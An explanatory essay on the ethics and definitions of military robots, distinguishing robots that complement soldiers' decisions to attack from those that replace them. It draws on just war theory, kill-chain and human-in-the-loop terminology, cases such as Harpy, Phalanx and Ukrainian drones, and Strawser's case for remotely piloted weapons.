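# Military Robots That Complement Soldiers and Military Robots That Replace Them

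## Robotic weapons and the steps of an attack

Military robots are machines that sense their surroundings and act in them for an armed force. Armies use them to dispose of bombs, carry loads, watch borders and attack. Some robots extend what a soldier can see, reach or survive, while a person still decides on each attack. Others select the target themselves, taking over part of what soldiers do when they kill. Philosophers, lawyers and governments disagree about how much that change matters morally. Their arguments use a small set of terms from engineering, military practice and the ethics of war.

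### What makes a weapon robotic

There is no agreed definition of a robot. *Robo-Wars*, a 2014 Oxford policy paper by Leveringhaus and Giacca, defines it broadly as an artificial device that perceives its environment and acts purposefully within it, using sensors, a body, motors and governing software. Many military robots that fit this definition harm no one. British troops in Afghanistan used Dragon Runner, which fits in a backpack, to find and dispose of improvised bombs. Boston Dynamics built BigDog to carry loads over rough ground.

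In *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, the political philosopher Leveringhaus (2022) counts an object as a weapon only if somebody designed it specifically to inflict harm on another party. A person can use a butter knife as a weapon by stabbing someone with it, but the knife is still not a weapon, because nobody designed butter knives for stabbing. The harm from a weapon usually comes from a kinetic effect, meaning that something hits the target or explodes.

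A robotic weapon is a robot that carries a payload designed to harm. It is also uninhabited, meaning that nobody sits inside it, unlike a tank. Someone may still be steering it, perhaps from another continent, or it may operate without anyone steering it. Samsung's SGR-A1, a fixed sentry robot in the Korean Demilitarized Zone, has two machine guns and can track and identify targets up to 2.5 kilometres away. When Leveringhaus and Giacca wrote, a human operator controlled it remotely, though they thought the same machine could in principle work without one.

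### One strike in five steps

Militaries call the sequence of an attack the kill chain. Leveringhaus and Giacca divide it into five steps: observe, analyse, decide, act and assess. The US Air Force has a six-step version, "find, fix, track, target, engage, assess". Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000) traces this version to a 1996 speech by the service's chief of staff, Ronald Fogleman. Both lists describe the same activity, but the shorter one is easier to use.

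One example is an MQ-9 Reaper, a remotely piloted aircraft with cameras, radar and missiles, sent to destroy a vehicle carrying enemy fighters. According to the U.S. Air Force's *MQ-9 Reaper* fact sheet, its basic crew is a pilot who controls the aircraft and commands the mission, and a second crew member who operates the sensors and guides the weapons. Creech Air Force Base's *MQ-9 Reaper Fact Sheet* describes an arrangement in which a team near the war zone handles take-off and landing while a crew in the continental United States runs the rest of the mission over a satellite link.

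The strike might go like this.

1. **Observe.** The sensor operator searches a road with the aircraft's camera and picks up a vehicle.
2. **Analyse.** The crew, with whatever intelligence other people send them, work out what they are looking at. Is it the right vehicle? Who is in it, and who is walking beside the road?
3. **Decide.** A person concludes that this vehicle is to be attacked now. That person may be the pilot, or a commander whose clearance the pilot needs.
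4. **Act.** The pilot releases a missile and the sensor operator guides it.
5. **Assess.** Both watch the screen to see what the missile hit and whether the job is done.

The aircraft contributes a great deal to the first and fourth steps and nothing to the third, even when it flies itself. *361st Expeditionary Attack Squadron MQ-9 Reaper Fact Sheet* (Bentley, 2022) notes that a Reaper that loses its link can fly autonomously to a preprogrammed area and wait there until the crew regains control. A drone can therefore fly autonomously but have no autonomy in attacking, so the phrase "autonomous drone" leaves unclear which functions are autonomous.

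### In, on and out of the loop

In the strike just described the human is *in the loop*. No missile leaves the aircraft unless a person decides to attack this vehicle.

Now suppose the aircraft has different software, which searches the road, compares what the camera picks up with a stored profile of a vehicle type, and selects a match. The crew are now *on the loop*. They watch and can override the software, but if they do nothing, the missile launches, whereas before it needed their order.

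Finally, the aircraft can operate without a crew. A commander activates it with an instruction to destroy any vehicle of a certain type in a certain valley that afternoon, and nobody stands by to intervene. This is called *out of the loop*. People still built the target profile, picked the valley and launched the aircraft, but none of them chose the specific vehicle it attacks.

Weapons of roughly this last kind already exist. The legal scholar Aurel Sari, in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), describes Harpy, an Israeli munition that an operator can launch into an area without knowing where any target is. It circles, searches for radar emissions, compares each signal with a library of hostile air-defence radars and dives on a match, breaking off if the radar stops emitting. Humans decide beforehand that active hostile radars are lawful targets, assemble the library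 and set how close a match has to be, and the weapon then selects and attacks a particular radar.

Sari uses the case to argue more generally that selecting a target is a series of filtering steps spread over many people. It begins with political guidance about which kinds of target may be attacked at all, and it ends with somebody confirming that the object about to be hit is the intended one. When selection is handed to a machine, the machine takes over some of these steps and people keep the others. The machine must take over the last step, because a general finding that mobile rocket launchers are military objectives does not establish whether the object a sensor has just detected is a launcher or, in Sari's example, an ice-cream van.

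The boundary between on and out of the loop is blurry, and *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry on AI in war, treats it as a difference of degree. Its example is a sentry gun that fires at anything moving in a given zone after a commander switches it on. The entry classes the gun as out of the loop, even though the commander could switch it off again, because once it is running it selects and engages targets by itself. The entry adds that people may in theory be able to intervene with the US Navy's Phalanx gun or Israel's Iron Dome interceptors, but they cannot monitor and react at anything like the machine's speed. This seems right, and it makes "on the loop" a weaker assurance than it sounds, because the term covers a supervisor with half a second to react as well as one with two minutes and a clear picture.

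Writers apply the labels differently. The same entry classifies a self-aiming rifle as an on-the-loop weapon, although its user selects the target and the machine only times the shot. Leveringhaus's test is whether an operator decides in real time to apply force to a target, and by that test the rifle looks more like an in-the-loop weapon.

### Automated, autonomous, and why the definitions are still in dispute

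As a rule of thumb, Leveringhaus distinguishes autonomous machines from automated ones by their more flexible response to their surroundings, which makes them harder to predict. A weapon programmed to destroy enemy tanks is limited to that type of target, but nobody can say in advance which tank it will attack, or where and when. An automated arm on a car assembly line is easier to predict because its surroundings are so orderly. Leveringhaus and Giacca therefore place autonomous weapons on a continuum with older machinery such as missile defences, but they warn that small differences of degree can have large ethical consequences.

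On this usage, a weapon can operate with humans out of the loop and still be merely automated, as a landmine is. On the most common official definition, however, a landmine is an autonomous weapon.

Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a draft from November, sort existing definitions into two families. The US Department of Defense, the International Committee of the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch share the "standard" view, which counts a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets with no further action by an operator. The US wording expressly includes weapons a human supervises and can override, so it covers both human-on-the-loop and human-out-of-the-loop weapons.

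They mainly object that the standard view is too broad. It covers missile interceptors that have been in service for decades. Read literally, it also covers combat dogs, the bats that American researchers hoped to fit with incendiaries in the Second World War, and arguably human soldiers. It might even cover a chatbot that picks out foreign civilians online and sends them propaganda. The word "can" also makes the view too narrow in some cases. A drone with a broken targeting computer cannot select anything, so on a strict reading the rules would not cover it until someone repaired it.

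The "demanding" view adds conditions. In a 2017 doctrine paper that it has since replaced, the British Ministry of Defence reserved the word "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", and said that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. Because the definition was so strict, this statement committed Britain to very little. In 2022, the scholars Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard proposed a fuller version, which defines an autonomous weapon as an artificial agent that can change its own internal states to pursue a goal and may also be able to change the rules by which it does so.

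Lundgren and Wood object that no military could lawfully deploy a weapon that rewrote its own rules in the field, because no one could test it properly beforehand. Requiring this ability would therefore make all autonomous weapons unlawful by definition. This is a good objection to definitions that require it, but it is less fair to Taddeo and Blanchard's, which makes rule-changing optional. A machine can change its internal states without changing its rules, for example by updating its estimate of where a tank has gone.

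Their own definition is deliberately minimal. It covers any machine-based weapon system that, if working properly, can identify, select and engage targets after activation without human input at the time. The term "machine-based" excludes dogs and soldiers, and the clause about working properly means that a broken drone still counts. Anyone who needs more precision can state how autonomous the weapon is, in which functions, and whether its designers meant it for use against people or objects. Specifying the functions is the most useful of these additions because, as they say, letting a machine track a target that a person has already identified is much less fraught than letting it find one.

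Lundgren and Wood treat "automated" and "autonomous" as points on a sliding scale, and they hold that machines anywhere on it only execute processes and never make decisions in a morally relevant sense. That is a large philosophical claim for a paper whose definitions are meant to be neutral. Still, it suggests a safe way to read ordinary talk of weapons that "choose" their targets. We can take it to mean only that the weapon's own processing, rather than a person, determines which object gets hit.

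Governments have also disagreed about this. A United Nations expert group in Geneva debated for two years whether "identify" belonged beside "select" and "engage", dropping the word in May 2025 and restoring it that December. One worry, Sari reports, was that a state could give a human a nominal part in one function and then claim that the weapon fell outside the definition. In September 2026 the group agreed on a characterization covering weapons capable of identifying, selecting and engaging a target in a way that results in death, without intervention by a human operating them. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair explained that the test is what a weapon can do, regardless of what its designers intended. The chair also made a distinction that bears directly on the valley strike. Attackers who pick out a particular enemy formation have determined the targets themselves, but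 if they name only a category and the system determines which objects within it to attack, the weapon still falls under the characterization. This is still a working text, and JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that the treaty conference that followed in November ended without a mandate to negotiate binding rules.

### Who may be killed in war

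The moral vocabulary comes from just war theory, which covers when it is permissible to go to war and what it is permissible to do in one. Most current work either follows or disputes Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), which treats these as separate questions. The debate about robotic weapons is mostly about conduct in war.

In the example of the vehicle on the road, Walzer would call the fighters inside *combatants*, whom the enemy may kill intentionally, and the people walking past *non-combatants*, whom nobody may kill intentionally. Combatants are typically soldiers and non-combatants typically civilians, with some grey areas. Critics of Walzer ask instead whether each person is *liable to attack*, meaning that he or she has lost the moral claim not to be attacked, for instance by being responsible for an unjust threat to others. The two tests often give the same result,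 but they give different results for a soldier defending a country against an unjust invasion, who is plainly a combatant but has done nothing obvious to lose that claim.

*Distinction* is the rule that attackers must tell combatants and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, and direct their attacks only at the former. Lundgren and Wood observe that automated methods identify tanks and other platforms more reliably than they judge whether a person is a combatant. Leveringhaus doubted in 2022 that machines could ever make that judgement about a person. In his ethical discussion, however, he assumes a weapon that always identifies its targets correctly, and asks whether it would be wrong to program even that weapon to kill people.

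When civilians are near a lawful target, *proportionality* forbids the attack if the expected incidental harm to them would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. Destroying a rocket launcher that is about to fire might justify a risk to civilians that destroying a truck full of blankets would not. The attacker therefore has to know what the target is and what surrounds it. Sari points out that nobody can know either when activating a weapon that will find its target later.

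Proportionality assumes that killing civilians as a side effect can sometimes be permissible when killing them on purpose is not. Leveringhaus explains the difference between *intended and foreseen harm* with two bombers. Tim bombs civilians to frighten the enemy into surrender. Tom bombs a munitions factory, knowing that people who live near it will die. Tom's raid would have succeeded just as well if the neighbourhood had been empty, but Tim needed the deaths to bring about the surrender. Under the doctrine of double effect, Tim's bombing is wrong, while Tom's may be permissible, provided that the harm is proportionate and he has taken due care to avoid it.

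A person who programs an autonomous weapon to kill civilians differs from Tim only in the tool used, and Leveringhaus sees no moral difference between them. It is harder to classify the commander who launches the aircraft into the valley and later learns that it destroyed a school bus whose outline fit the profile. The commander didn't intend those deaths and didn't foresee them as specifically as Tom, who knew which bomb would cause deaths and where. But anyone launching such a weapon could foresee that it might make a mistake of this kind.

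## Complementing a soldier and replacing one

"Robots will replace soldiers" can mean several things. Soldiers may no longer need to be at the scene, as when a machine approaches a roadside bomb while its operator waits behind a wall. A machine may do a job that soldiers used to do, such as holding an aircraft level or keeping a gun trained on a moving target. Or software, rather than soldiers, may decide what to shoot at.

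A *complementing robot* is a military robot that extends a soldier's abilities while a human still decides on each use of force. A *replacing robot* takes over the soldier's decision to attack a particular target. Some people call these "human-augmenting" and "human-replacing" robots. An army could therefore withdraw all its soldiers from a battlefield and still fight with only complementing robots, if humans elsewhere decided on each use of force.

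### Presence, tasks and decisions

A person decides on a particular target by picking out an object and choosing to hit it. They can pick it out by sight, by its track on a radar screen, or, for a building, by its coordinates. One check is to ask what would count as a miss. If a pilot fires at one truck and the missile hits the truck behind it, the missile has missed. If a commander sends out a weapon to destroy any truck it finds, hitting either truck counts as a success, and nobody has decided on a particular one.

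The person who decides whom to attack can be badly wrong. Aircrew who mistake a wedding party for a convoy of fighters have still decided to attack those people, so armies can commit atrocities with robots that complement soldiers.

A machine can replace a soldier's presence, tasks or decisions separately. A remotely piloted drone removes the pilot from danger but leaves the pilot to make the decisions. An autopilot takes over the task of flying but leaves the pilot on board and making the decisions. In *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, Sparrow and Henschke (2023) expect machines to take over decisions while soldiers stay on the battlefield. They argue that software has improved faster than robot bodies. It can already find and rank targets by combining drone footage, satellite images and helmet cameras, but clearing a building or hauling shells through snow still takes people. They think the likely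 team of the future will resemble the minotaur of Greek myth, with human bodies under a machine head. Soldiers will carry and load the weapons, and software will choose the targets, aim and fire.

If replacement means absence from the battlefield, no machine has replaced these soldiers, although their part in the killing has shrunk to lifting and carrying. The same definition would count a Reaper pilot in Nevada, thousands of miles from the war, as replaced, even though the pilot does far more of the work that matters.

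An example in which the only change is whether a person decides to fire shows why that decision matters so much. A machine gun stands on a motorised mount at an empty border post. On Monday, an operator watching through its camera fires at a man she takes for an infiltrator. On Tuesday, the software fires at a similar man with no operator watching. The post is empty and the same motors aim the gun on both days, but only on Monday could somebody ask whether the man was a soldier or a lost farmer, whether he was trying to give himself up, and who was walking behind him. Moving the operator from a distant control room to the post would greatly increase her own danger, but a person would still be judging whether to shoot the man.

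A soldier's physical presence still matters morally. In *Military 2.0* (2010), the philosopher Patrick Lin worries that robots make war more likely, because fewer casualties on the side that deploys them make going to war politically easier. This worry is serious, but it applies as much to today's Reaper as to an autonomous successor, so it cannot distinguish the two. Tasks can matter too, because whoever analyses the information shapes what the decision-maker sees, and someone who merely approves a machine's recommendations may be deciding in name only.

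### Where the distinction comes from

No single author coined it, and the early sources draw it in different places.

Lin treats robotics and human enhancement as two routes to a better fighter. Both affect the human side of war, he writes, by "replacing human combatants from the theater of war or upgrading them". His distinction differs from the one between replacing a soldier and complementing one. Lin uses "upgrading" to mean changing the soldier, such as with drugs or a mechanised suit that gives the wearer great strength. An enhancement has to be part of the body or worn so closely that it is always on, which rules out ordinary binoculars and would rule out a drone. He uses "replacing" to mean taking the soldier out of the theatre of war. A Reaper crew in Nevada therefore falls on Lin's "replacing" side, even though the crew make every decision to fire.

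Leveringhaus and Giacca come closer, recommending to manufacturers and armed forces that machine autonomy should "enhance human decision-making, not substitute for it". This recommendation is plainly about decisions, but it is only one clause in a list of design advice, alongside a call for operators to be able to override the robot at any stage, and they don't develop it into a theory.

In his 2016 book, *Ethics and Autonomous Weapons*, Leveringhaus sets technical defects aside and asks whether anything of moral value is still lost when a machine replaces a human who could feel empathy or show mercy. Leveringhaus (2022) later objected that autonomous weapons replace human agency with artificial agency. Of the early versions of this argument, his is the closest to the distinction between complementing and replacing robots.

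Paul Scharre, a former US infantryman and Pentagon official who works on defence policy, made the military version of the argument. In *The Human Element in Robotic Warfare*, Scharre (2015) wrote that autonomous systems will no more replace warfighters than firearms, steamships or tanks did. Sailors on steamships no longer worked the rigging, but they were still sailors. His model for the future was "centaur" chess, in which a human plays with a computer program as a partner. Garry Kasparov developed it after losing to IBM's Deep Blue. Elsewhere that year, Scharre (2015) explained that the program advises and the human makes the final decision on each move. In one tournament, two amateurs with three PCs beat a field of grandmasters and supercomputers. In *Human-Machine Combat Teaming*, Scharre (2015) noted that Robert Work, then the deputy defence secretary, had made human-machine teaming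 a core part of the Pentagon's strategy for keeping its technological edge.

Chess is now a poor example of the value of centaurs, or human-machine teams, because programs are so strong that a human partner adds little or nothing to their play. If the case for centaurs in war rests on performance alone, it will also fail, one task at a time, as machines improve.

Scharre has a better argument, which doesn't depend on humans aiming well. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), he separates three roles a person can play in an attack. An *essential operator* is someone the weapon cannot work properly without. A *moral agent* judges whether the force is appropriate. A *fail-safe* can step in when the weapon goes wrong or the situation changes.

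His example comes from the Kosovo war. On 17 April 1999, two American F-15Es targeted a mobile radar in Serbia with a missile that a crew member steers by watching video from a camera in its nose. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture sharpened and the crew saw what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the weapons officer steered the missile into an empty field. Analysts who reviewed the tape found no radar, but they saw the unmistakable outline of a Serbian Orthodox church.

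The officer was playing all three roles, but they can be separated. Scharre imagines a satellite-guided bomb that steers itself, with a crew who can watch the target area and call the bomb off. The crew are no longer essential operators, but they can still judge the strike and stop it. So a machine can take over a task, even the whole task of hitting the target, without taking over the decision. Scharre expects machines to operate weapons better than people in many cases, but thinks the judging and stopping are far harder to automate.

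The centaur idea covers more than complementing robots. Sparrow and Henschke, who credit Scharre with the phrase "centaur warfighting", point out that he applies it to systems with a human on the loop as well as in it, and seems to allow even more distant supervision. Alexander (2025), in *Conscientious Centaurs*, uses the term in discussing weapons that may kill without a final human judgement. A centaur team can therefore include a replacing robot. Whether it does depends on who chooses the targets.

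### Hard cases

The table puts that question to eight kinds of equipment, along with the questions about presence and tasks.

| System | Does it keep a soldier out of danger? | What the machine does | Who settles on the particular target? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb-disposal robot | Yes | Approaches and handles the bomb | The operator |
| Piloted drone | Yes | Flies, films, carries missiles | The crew |
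| Shell with a proximity fuze | No | Times the explosion | The gun crew |
| Homing missile fired at a tracked aircraft | Partly | Steers to the aircraft | The pilot |
| Landmine | Yes | Explodes when triggered | Nobody |
| SGR-A1 sentry gun | Yes | Tracks and identifies people | The operator, if there is one |
| Missile defence in automatic mode | No | Detects, selects, fires | The software |
| Uncrewed aircraft flying with a piloted one | Partly | Flies, senses, carries weapons | The pilot, while the link holds |

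Bomb-disposal robots take over a soldier's physical work, but not the decision to attack anybody. They go where a soldier used to go and do what the soldier did by hand, so they look like the purest case of replacement. Lin reports that one family of them, PackBot, has saved thousands of lives. People would still decide whom to attack if someone turned the robot into a weapon. In July 2016, police in Dallas used a bomb-disposal robot to carry an explosive to a gunman they had chosen as the target, and killed him with it.

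A *piloted drone* is a complementing robot for the same reason, even though its crew work far from the battlefield. In the ICRC's *Distance, weapons technology and humanity in armed conflict* (2017), Leveringhaus observes that the drone operator sees the target and the aftermath, whereas the person who programs an autonomous weapon sees neither. The two may be equally far from the victim, but only the operator has any information about that victim to base a decision on.

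American and British engineers developed the *proximity fuze* in the Second World War so that a shell would burst near an aircraft without needing a direct hit. A piece in The Conversation describes the fuze as augmenting human decision-making and sometimes removing the human from the loop altogether. The first description fits an anti-aircraft gun, because the crew chooses the aircraft and the fuze sets only the moment of the explosion, which no gunner could judge from the ground. Because the fuze does this without human control, CEPA's *Between Killer Robots and Flawless AI* classes such shells as automatic weapons. But the fuze cannot seek out a different aircraft, so it takes over only one task within the "act" step of the kill chain.

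A *homing missile* does more on its own. A pilot sees an enemy aircraft on radar, often far beyond visual range, and fires an AMRAAM, an American air-to-air missile that finishes the journey using its own radar. The pilot generally cannot recall it. *From Land Mines to Drones, Tech Has Driven Fears About Autonomous Arms* (Lipton, 2023) reports that Scharre compares such missiles to a police dog sent after a suspect and credits them with "limited autonomy". The comparison works because the police have picked the suspect, so if the dog bites a bystander, something has gone wrong. American policy reflects this by calling homing munitions semi-autonomous. *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare* (Horowitz, 2016) quotes the 2012 definition, under which a semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only "individual targets or specific target groups" that a human operator has selected.

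Missiles that home on radar signals are harder to classify. ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* describes a pilot who fires at a particular enemy radar, believing it to be a legitimate target. Some distance out, the missile switches on its seeker, detects a radar and dives, with nobody supervising. The radar it detects may be on the roof of a school. Harpy, a circling munition that searches an area for any hostile radar, attacks in a similar way, but nobody has a particular radar in mind when it is launched. The first weapon therefore complements the pilot while Harpy replaces one, and the difference lies mostly in what people knew at launch. A crew who fired the first missile on the chance that some radar might switch on would be using it much like Harpy.

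Horowitz gives this little weight. He argues that with munitions, a person still judges, presumably on sufficient information, that firing is necessary, so he sees little ethical difference between an autonomous munition, a semi-autonomous one and arguably even a bullet. He has a point about predictability, since Harpy runs no complicated algorithm. But he concedes that Harpy will destroy a radar on top of a school as readily as one on a military base. The person launching Harpy cannot look at the target first, as someone firing a rifle can, because nobody has found it yet.

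*Landmines* fit the word "replacing" poorly. People bury a mine and leave, and whoever steps on it sets it off. No person chooses that victim, and no victim counts as a "miss", because the mine is built to go off under anyone heavy enough. In that respect it resembles a replacing robot with extremely crude software. Yet Lin denies that conventional mines are robots, and the American directive on autonomy in weapons, which Scharre (2023) annotated when the Pentagon revised it, explicitly excludes mines. They are probably best treated as weapons that remove the decision without transferring it to anything else. This makes them a poor precedent for defenders of autonomous weapons. Mines show that armies have long killed without deciding on each victim, but many states have banned anti-personnel mines, partly because they go on killing after a war ends.

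The *SGR-A1*, a South Korean sentry gun, could complement soldiers or replace them with the same hardware. It complements them under remote control, and would replace them if its owners let it fire without an operator. Lin describes border sentries in Israel and South Korea as machines that challenge trespassers and "can shoot them" if they fail to identify themselves, but this description does not specify who decides to shoot.

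When the commander declared the border strip off limits, nobody was thinking of the particular people who would later enter it, such as a defector who would cross the next spring. This weakens the possible reply that the commander had already decided to shoot everyone who enters. Choosing a group of people who are already there, such as a patrol that a lookout has spotted, is different because somebody can look at them and find out who they are.

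Missile defence systems are the clearest examples of robots in regular service that replace soldiers, and the least troubling. Horowitz explains that the operator of a close-in gun such as the US Navy's Phalanx normally identifies an incoming missile or aircraft and fires at it. When too many arrive at once, the operator switches to automatic mode, and the computer picks the targets and shoots until somebody stops it. Scharre counted at least thirty countries whose defences have such modes. The American C-RAM, which protects bases from rockets and mortar shells, uses much the same technology. Its radars find and track the incoming rounds, and it draws its own no-fire zones around friendly aircraft, but a human confirms each target before it fires. Officially, then, C-RAM complements a soldier while Phalanx in automatic mode replaces one, though Sparrow and Henschke suspect that operators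 of both seldom override the machine.

Phalanx can be called a replacing robot even though most people accept it. An incoming missile has no right not to be attacked, and there is rarely much to deliberate about. Scharre adds that these systems defend places with people in them, target objects rather than people, and are located where a crew can physically shut them down. They can still do harm. In 2003 an American Patriot battery shot down allied aircraft, and Horowitz notes that nobody was held personally accountable for the malfunction. Weapons built to attack objects can also kill the people inside those objects, and Lundgren and Wood point out that the designers may intend those deaths.

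The last case is the *uncrewed aircraft that flies with a piloted one*, often called a loyal wingman, such as Australia's Ghost Bat. It is meant to fly ahead into danger while a human in a nearby aircraft authorises its attacks over a short, jam-resistant link. While the link works, the aircraft is clearly a complementing robot. Scharre gives three possible rules for when the link fails. Under "fail-safe" the aircraft attacks only what a human had already approved. Under "fail-dangerous" it may also use limited lethal force to defend itself. Under "fail-deadly" it may attack new targets that nobody has approved. A fail-deadly aircraft therefore becomes a replacing robot whenever the enemy jams its link. Because enemies will try to do this, buyers should first ask which rule the aircraft follows.

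### Ukraine and Russia in 2025 and 2026

All these possibilities have appeared in the war in Ukraine. Ground robots carry ammunition, bring back the wounded and lay mines, and some have machine guns. People steer them and fire the guns by remote control. In July 2025 Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade announced that it had captured a Russian position in the Kharkiv region and taken prisoners using flying drones and ground robots packed with explosives, without any of its own infantry. The machines entirely replaced the soldiers' physical presence on the battlefield, but pilots and drivers still chose what to hit.

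A pilot flies a small attack drone by watching its camera feed, and the radio link tends to break just before impact, when the drone drops low or comes near a jammer. Both sides have therefore fielded drones that guide themselves over the last stretch. The pilot finds a vehicle, marks it on the screen and confirms. Software then tracks the vehicle by comparing each new camera image with the one before, and steers the drone into it even if the link breaks.

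The pilot has completed the observing, analysing and deciding steps of the kill chain, and the machine takes over the final part of acting. The drone is therefore a complementing robot, like a homing missile but cheaper. If it slides off the marked truck and hits a car, it has missed. The pilot does lose the chance to do what the F-15E officer did over Serbia with three seconds left, but that chance was a fail-safe after a human decision, and the machine makes no decision in the pilot's place.

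A drone that finds a truck to attack by itself is a replacing robot. In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence described a Russian drone called V2U, whose main feature, it said, was searching for and selecting targets by itself. If the description is accurate, the V2U is a replacing robot, even though people launch it and choose the area. From the ground it might look just like the drone with last-stretch guidance. To tell them apart, an observer would have to know whether anybody had marked the truck.

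This fits with *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons* (Bächle and Bareis, 2025), which describes weapons completely beyond human control as largely a conceptual possibility rather than a military reality. A robot can replace a soldier without being beyond human control, because it only needs to take over one decision.

### Is the difference only one of degree?

Sceptics can use a series of cases to make the line between complementing a soldier and replacing one seem to vanish. One pilot attacks a particular tank, and another attacks any of the five tanks in a column. A third sends a weapon after any tank in the valley that afternoon, and a fourth after any tank in the province that month. Each instruction is a little looser than the last, and at no point does the machine suddenly start deciding. Sceptics can add that even a homing missile has to distinguish its target from the clutter on its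 radar.

According to Tech Monitor's account of the Red Cross position, the user of an autonomous weapon does not choose or even know the specific target, or the precise time or place of the strike. How much the user doesn't know can vary, so how worried we should be about a robot that replaces a soldier is a matter of degree. Someone who sends a weapon into an empty stretch of sea for ten minutes knows much more about all three than someone who sends one over a city for a week.

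The homing missile sorts radar echoes to find the aircraft the pilot chose, and if it locks on to an airliner, it has failed. For the weapon in the valley, hitting any tank is a success. The column of five tanks complicates this only slightly, since hitting a tank outside the column would be a miss. Between the column and the valley there will be cases nobody can classify with confidence, such as a column last seen an hour ago that other vehicles may have joined, but most useful distinctions have such cases.

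The objection is stronger against the demanding definitions of autonomy, which depend on how intelligent the machine is, because intelligence does come in small increments. It is much easier to determine whether a person has specifically chosen the target, and Just Security counts clarity as the advantage of a definition based on that question.

A more practical version of the objection is that the moment of attack is the wrong place to look for human judgement. Deveraux (2026) urges the US Department of War to define appropriate human judgement throughout the engagement process, rather than fixate on what an operator can do after activating an autonomous weapon. This is good advice about control, since choosing the area and time carefully can prevent many deaths, and the existing American requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" already allows for it.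 But a commander who exercises judgement beforehand can only judge what the weapon will probably meet. The commander does not decide about the person who actually walks into view, so using a replacing robot responsibly does not make it a complementing one.

### Can human and machine agency be separated?

A deeper objection comes from philosophers of technology who build on the work of Don Ihde. They deny that people are active users and machines passive tools, and argue that technology always shapes what we perceive and what seems possible to us. A drone operator sees a figure on a screen, in a system built for finding targets, perhaps with software flagging the figure as suspicious, and so has to interpret a person whom a machine has already interpreted. The sociologist Werner Rammert speaks of actions that emerge from a mixture of people, machines and programs. On this view, agency in drone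 warfare is hybrid, so there was never a purely human decision for a robot to complement or replace, and Leveringhaus's contrast between human and artificial agency assumes a separation that doesn't exist.

The description of the operator's situation is convincing, but the conclusion goes too far. Human decisions have always depended on other people and on things. A general in 1916 knew the front only through maps, telephones and lieutenants' reports, yet we can still say that the general, not the map, ordered the attack. Several contributors can be indispensable to a result and still contribute different things. The crew of the piloted drone can prevent a strike by refusing to fire the missile. If the Ukrainian description of the V2U is right, nobody can stop it from attacking a truck it finds after launch.

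In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini assume that humans and weapons share control, but argue that humans must keep certain roles: catching failures, answering for what happens, and exercising moral agency. Two of these roles are close to Scharre's. We can ask whether a given weapon leaves a person in those roles even if no operator is untouched by technology.

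Advocates of the hybrid view also need this distinction to make their best point. They worry that operators will come to trust the software too much and stop overriding it. A system that everyone calls complementing would then have become a replacing one, even with a human still at the controls. That can certainly happen, so an official diagram with a person in the loop proves very little. One has to find out what the operator could see, how long he or she had to decide, and whether operators ever override the software.

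## What remote control changes by itself

A person chooses the target of a Reaper strike and releases the weapon, so if something is wrong with this way of killing, the cause can't be that a machine replaced a soldier. Critics usually blame distance. Many people dislike autonomous weapons for what sounds like the same reason, because they imagine somebody killing strangers from far away in complete safety. That objection applies equally to the Reaper, so it can't show what is special about a weapon that selects its own targets.

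### Four kinds of distance

Writing for the ICRC, Leveringhaus distinguishes four kinds of distance in war. *Geographical distance* is the space between attacker and target. *Psychological distance* is how detached the attacker feels from the killing. *Causal distance* is the number of steps and agents between a person's decision and the harm that follows. *Temporal distance* is the time between that decision and the harm.

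Physical, psychological, causal and temporal distance often go together, but each can change without the others. A drone operator with post-traumatic stress is thousands of miles from the battlefield but psychologically close to it. In the Rwandan genocide of 1994, radical Hutus were physically close to the neighbours they hacked to death but psychologically distant from them, calling them cockroaches. A general who orders an attack on enemy tanks is at some causal distance from the deaths, because other people carry out the order, but a general who watches the attack may not feel detached. The American nuclear deterrent combines a lot of causal distance with very little temporal distance, because its long chain of command can act within minutes. A landmine can do the opposite, as when one soldier buries it and it kills a farmer twenty years later without anyone else on the soldier's side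 having done anything.

Remote control increases the physical distance between soldiers and their targets, while autonomy can increase the distance in time and causation. A Reaper crew in Nevada may be thousands of miles from their target, but they are close to it in time because the missile arrives soon after they release it. They are also fairly close causally. Other people pass them information and give permission, but the crew release the weapon and guide it. A commander who sends out an autonomous weapon might be much nearer to the target physically, but more happens between the commander's last decision and the death, which may come hours later.

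Leveringhaus gives geographical distance little weight in law. The laws of war require attackers to respect distinction, proportionality and precautions, and an operator who does so from another continent has broken no rule. Distance becomes a legal matter if it makes operators feel so detached that they start to target civilians. Leveringhaus is more worried about causal distance, which can spread responsibility thinly over many people and make it hard to change one's mind. But that problem grows with the number of causal steps, and a crew can be very far away without adding any.

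### Strawser's duty to use remote weapons

Some philosophers see the operator's distance from the fighting as an advantage of remote weapons. *Moral predators* (Strawser 2010) argues that an army fighting for a just cause has a duty to use remotely piloted aircraft when they can do the job. Bradley Strawser, a philosopher and former US Air Force officer, bases this argument on what commanders owe to the people they command.

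1. A commander who orders someone to achieve something good must not expose that person to a potentially lethal risk, unless taking the risk helps to achieve the good in a way that safer means could not. Strawser calls this the principle of unnecessary risk.
2. A remotely piloted aircraft removes nearly all the risk to its crew.
3. On some just missions, a remotely piloted aircraft can do what an inhabited one would do, without a significant loss of capability and without causing injustice or making things worse in some other way.
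4. On those missions, the commander must therefore send the remotely piloted aircraft.

Suppose a launcher is firing rockets at a town, and a remotely piloted Reaper or a crewed F-16 could destroy it equally well. If the commander sends the F-16 and the enemy shoots it down, it is hard to see how the commander could justify to the pilot's family having put the pilot at risk. Most people already accept that in bomb disposal, an officer should not send a soldier to cut the wires when a working robot is available.

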